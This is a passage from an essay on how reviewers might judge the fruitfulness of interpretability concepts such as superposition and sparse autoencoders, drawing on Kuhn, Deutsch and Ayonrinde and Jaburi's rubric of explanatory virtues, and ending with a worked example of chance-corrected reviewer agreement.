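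In the same issue, Sam Zimmerman reviewed uses of sparse autoencoders in biology. In a model trained on proteins, researchers found a feature that responds to the Nudix box, a pattern that occurs in certain enzymes. The feature was strongly active on one protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. This is close to what Kuhn meant by disclosing new phenomena, but it shows only that sparse autoencoders can find useful patterns, not that superposition is the right account of the network.

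Another of Zimmerman's examples, a feature in a DNA model, is harder to accept. The feature responds to viral DNA and to CRISPR spacers, the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a kind of immune memory. The review describes the feature as active only when the spacers keep their viral sequences, but also reports that it stayed active when researchers scrambled those sequences. Readers would have to consult the original study before drawing any conclusion from this example.

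Doubts about autoencoders grew after retraining produced different features and Google DeepMind reported negative results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers often make autoencoders wider, or let more features be active at once, without a clear reason. Some features also have little effect on the model's output. An explanation with this much freedom can fit almost anything. One revision they favour is to count the bits needed to describe the active features instead of the number of features. They say this gives a principled way to choose an autoencoder's width and avoids unwanted splitting, in which one feature breaks into several narrower ones.

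These doubts bear on three different claims. The most doubtful is that sparse autoencoders recover the single directions that represent features. Fel and colleagues' work on curves in InceptionV1 is evidence against the claim that each feature is a single direction, at least for some features. The claim that networks store more features than they have neurons has held up fairly well, though anyone who gives up single directions has to redefine what counts as one feature before counting them.

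A careful reviewer could have separated the first two claims in 2020, because Olah and colleagues stated the claim about directions explicitly and labelled it speculative. Asking them to separate the claims would have been better than asking them to prove superposition. The concept was clearly fruitful, and most of the work that exposed its problems would have made little sense without it.

### Objections

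The most obvious objection is that fruitfulness shows only in hindsight, and a program chair has to decide before then. Kuhn points out that Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If nobody had found other reasons to prefer it, people might have forgotten it.

The four questions avoid part of this problem because they concern what is already in the paper. They can't guarantee that promising papers will turn out well, and the evidence from ICLR suggests that reviewers are poor at recognising work that will change a field's direction. It therefore makes sense to judge a concept more than once. McMullin argues that a hypothesis's fertility over time helps to confirm it, so philosophers should not judge science from a single moment. Penn and Bauer similarly describe support for a project as changing along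 the way rather than following from one fixed verdict. TMLR already reassesses some papers through later certifications, and LessWrong reassesses some posts in its annual review.

Citation counts give some indication of a concept's fruitfulness after publication, but they also reflect fashion and the laboratory's prestige, and a citation may be no more than a sentence in an introduction. Superposition is a hard case because a famous company promoted it and several of the outside researchers who checked it later joined that company. Reading a sample of the citing papers, excluding those from the original group, is more informative. For each paper, the reviewer can ask whether the researchers would have done the same experiment without the concept. This is slow and requires judgement, but reading twenty papers this way would probably tell a reviewer more than counting several hundred citations.

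A more serious worry is that a false concept can keep many researchers busy. Sparse autoencoders, for example, attracted a lot of work before researchers ran some of the harshest tests. A reviewer who looked only at activity would have judged them fruitful before those results were in. This is a good reason to judge truth and fruitfulness separately, and to prefer concepts that lead to tests they could fail. Schindler's narrower sense of fertility, which requires successful new predictions, also helps because activity alone doesn't satisfy it. That standard is too strict for a first report but reasonable after several years.

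The objection that the criteria are vague has the least satisfactory answer. Kuhn admits that people can legitimately differ about how to apply each criterion and that the criteria often conflict. Simplicity, for example, favoured Copernicus in only one sense. His system needed one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two, to explain the main features of planetary motion, but it did not save astronomers any work in calculating positions. Kuhn responds by trusting the collective judgement of trained scientists. A newcomer might reply that this group is the problem, since established researchers will find their own concepts promising and may not understand an outsider's.

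Specific questions and anonymous review both reduce the advantage that insiders have. A reviewer who writes "I could not apply the definition to these four neurons" gives the author something to dispute or fix, which "not fruitful" does not. Insiders will still find it easier to think of the experiment that a concept makes possible, so reviewers should be willing to suggest one to an author who hasn't thought of one.

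### Scoring explanations by their virtues

*Evaluating Explanations* is a more ambitious attempt to make such judgements systematic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science and define most of them mathematically. They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria. Their rubric has three levels for each criterion, and they use it to compare methods of explaining networks. The table paraphrases four rows of the rubric.

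| Virtue | High | Weak | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitfulness | Rewards new predictions, even on test data chosen to break the explanation | Rewards new predictions on data of the same kind | Checks only the data used to build the explanation |
| Hard to vary | Checks that small changes would ruin the explanation | Makes some effort to avoid arbitrary parts | Ignores how easily one could change the parts |
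| Unification | Measures how well one account covers varied observations | Could recognise some links, but not in normal use | Gives no credit for a single account |
| Simplicity | Measures the length or complexity of the explanation | Uses a weaker measure, such as counting its parts | Ignores simplicity |

The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter misses her daughter makes a prediction, that winter arrives everywhere at once, and the prediction is false. But one could replace the goddess with any other character and the story would work just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons in a way that leaves no such freedom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit increases

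log P(x | E) − k(E)

where x is the data that E has to explain and k(E) measures how complex E is. This is a useful test for superposition. If researchers can explain any puzzling neuron by saying that it must contain one more hidden feature, the concept is too easy to vary. They should be able to say what would count against it, for example if features that often appear together shared neurons as readily as those that rarely do.

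"Fruitfulness" has a narrower meaning in this framework than it had for Carnap. It is P(x′ | E), the probability that an explanation E assigns to data x′ that nobody had when E was devised. The curve detectors would score well, because the researchers tested their label on drawings and rotated photographs. The 2020 account of superposition would score poorly because it came with little new data, although it led to far more research. The rubric measures how well an explanation generalises, which reviewers should care about, but it could easily miss a valuable new concept.

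Exploratory work also has trouble meeting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard for a good explanation. They require an explanation to meet their causal definition of mechanistic interpretability, and a description of what activates a neuron does not meet it. They worry that researchers could catalogue features like a biologist who names beetles without learning how they evolved, and write that "we do actually have to build a theory at some point". That is fair advice for the field, but it would be harsh to require a theory from every paper.

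The formulas may also suggest more precision than reviewers can achieve. There is no agreed way to calculate the probability of a set of activations given the sentence "this neuron detects curves". One of the proposed measures of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, can't be computed in general. In practice, reviewers would have to use the verbal rubric.

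Compact Proofs, the approach that does best in their comparison, avoids some of this vagueness. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a higher bound or a proof that takes less computation. Outsiders can check both the bound and the amount of computation, but nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. The approach also measures accuracy and simplicity more directly than fruitfulness.

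Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, while Duerr and Fischer use similar ones to decide what is worth working on. Duerr and Fischer point out that philosophers dispute whether virtues such as simplicity indicate truth, but disagree much less about using them to choose what to work on. They expect competent scientists to weigh the virtues against each other and to check that the same weighting leads to sensible judgments about well-understood past cases, but they don't expect this to produce a score. Their approach fits exploratory papers better because a reviewer can recommend publishing a promising concept without deciding whether it is true.

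### Review forms and agreement between reviewers

Existing review forms include criteria close to these questions. Distill credited conceptual progress in its worksheet, ICML asks about new lines of research, and the Alignment Journal requires insight. The most useful addition would be an instruction to try the concept on a new case, which none of the forms includes.

It is unclear how well reviewers would agree on whether a concept is fruitful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present their rubric as a way to make assessments reproducible, but they scored the methods themselves and do not report whether independent raters agreed. There is little reason to expect strong agreement, since committees in the NeurIPS experiments often disagreed about whole papers, and promise is probably harder to judge than soundness.

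A conference could find out fairly cheaply by adding the four questions to the form for one year without using the answers in decisions. It would have to correct for chance. Suppose two reviewers each say that 80 percent of papers suggest a new experiment. Even if they answered at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of papers. If they actually agreed on 75 percent, that would be only

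(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.22

or about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A form that asks reviewers to name the experiment would be harder to score, but area chairs could at least see whether two reviewers had the same one in mind.
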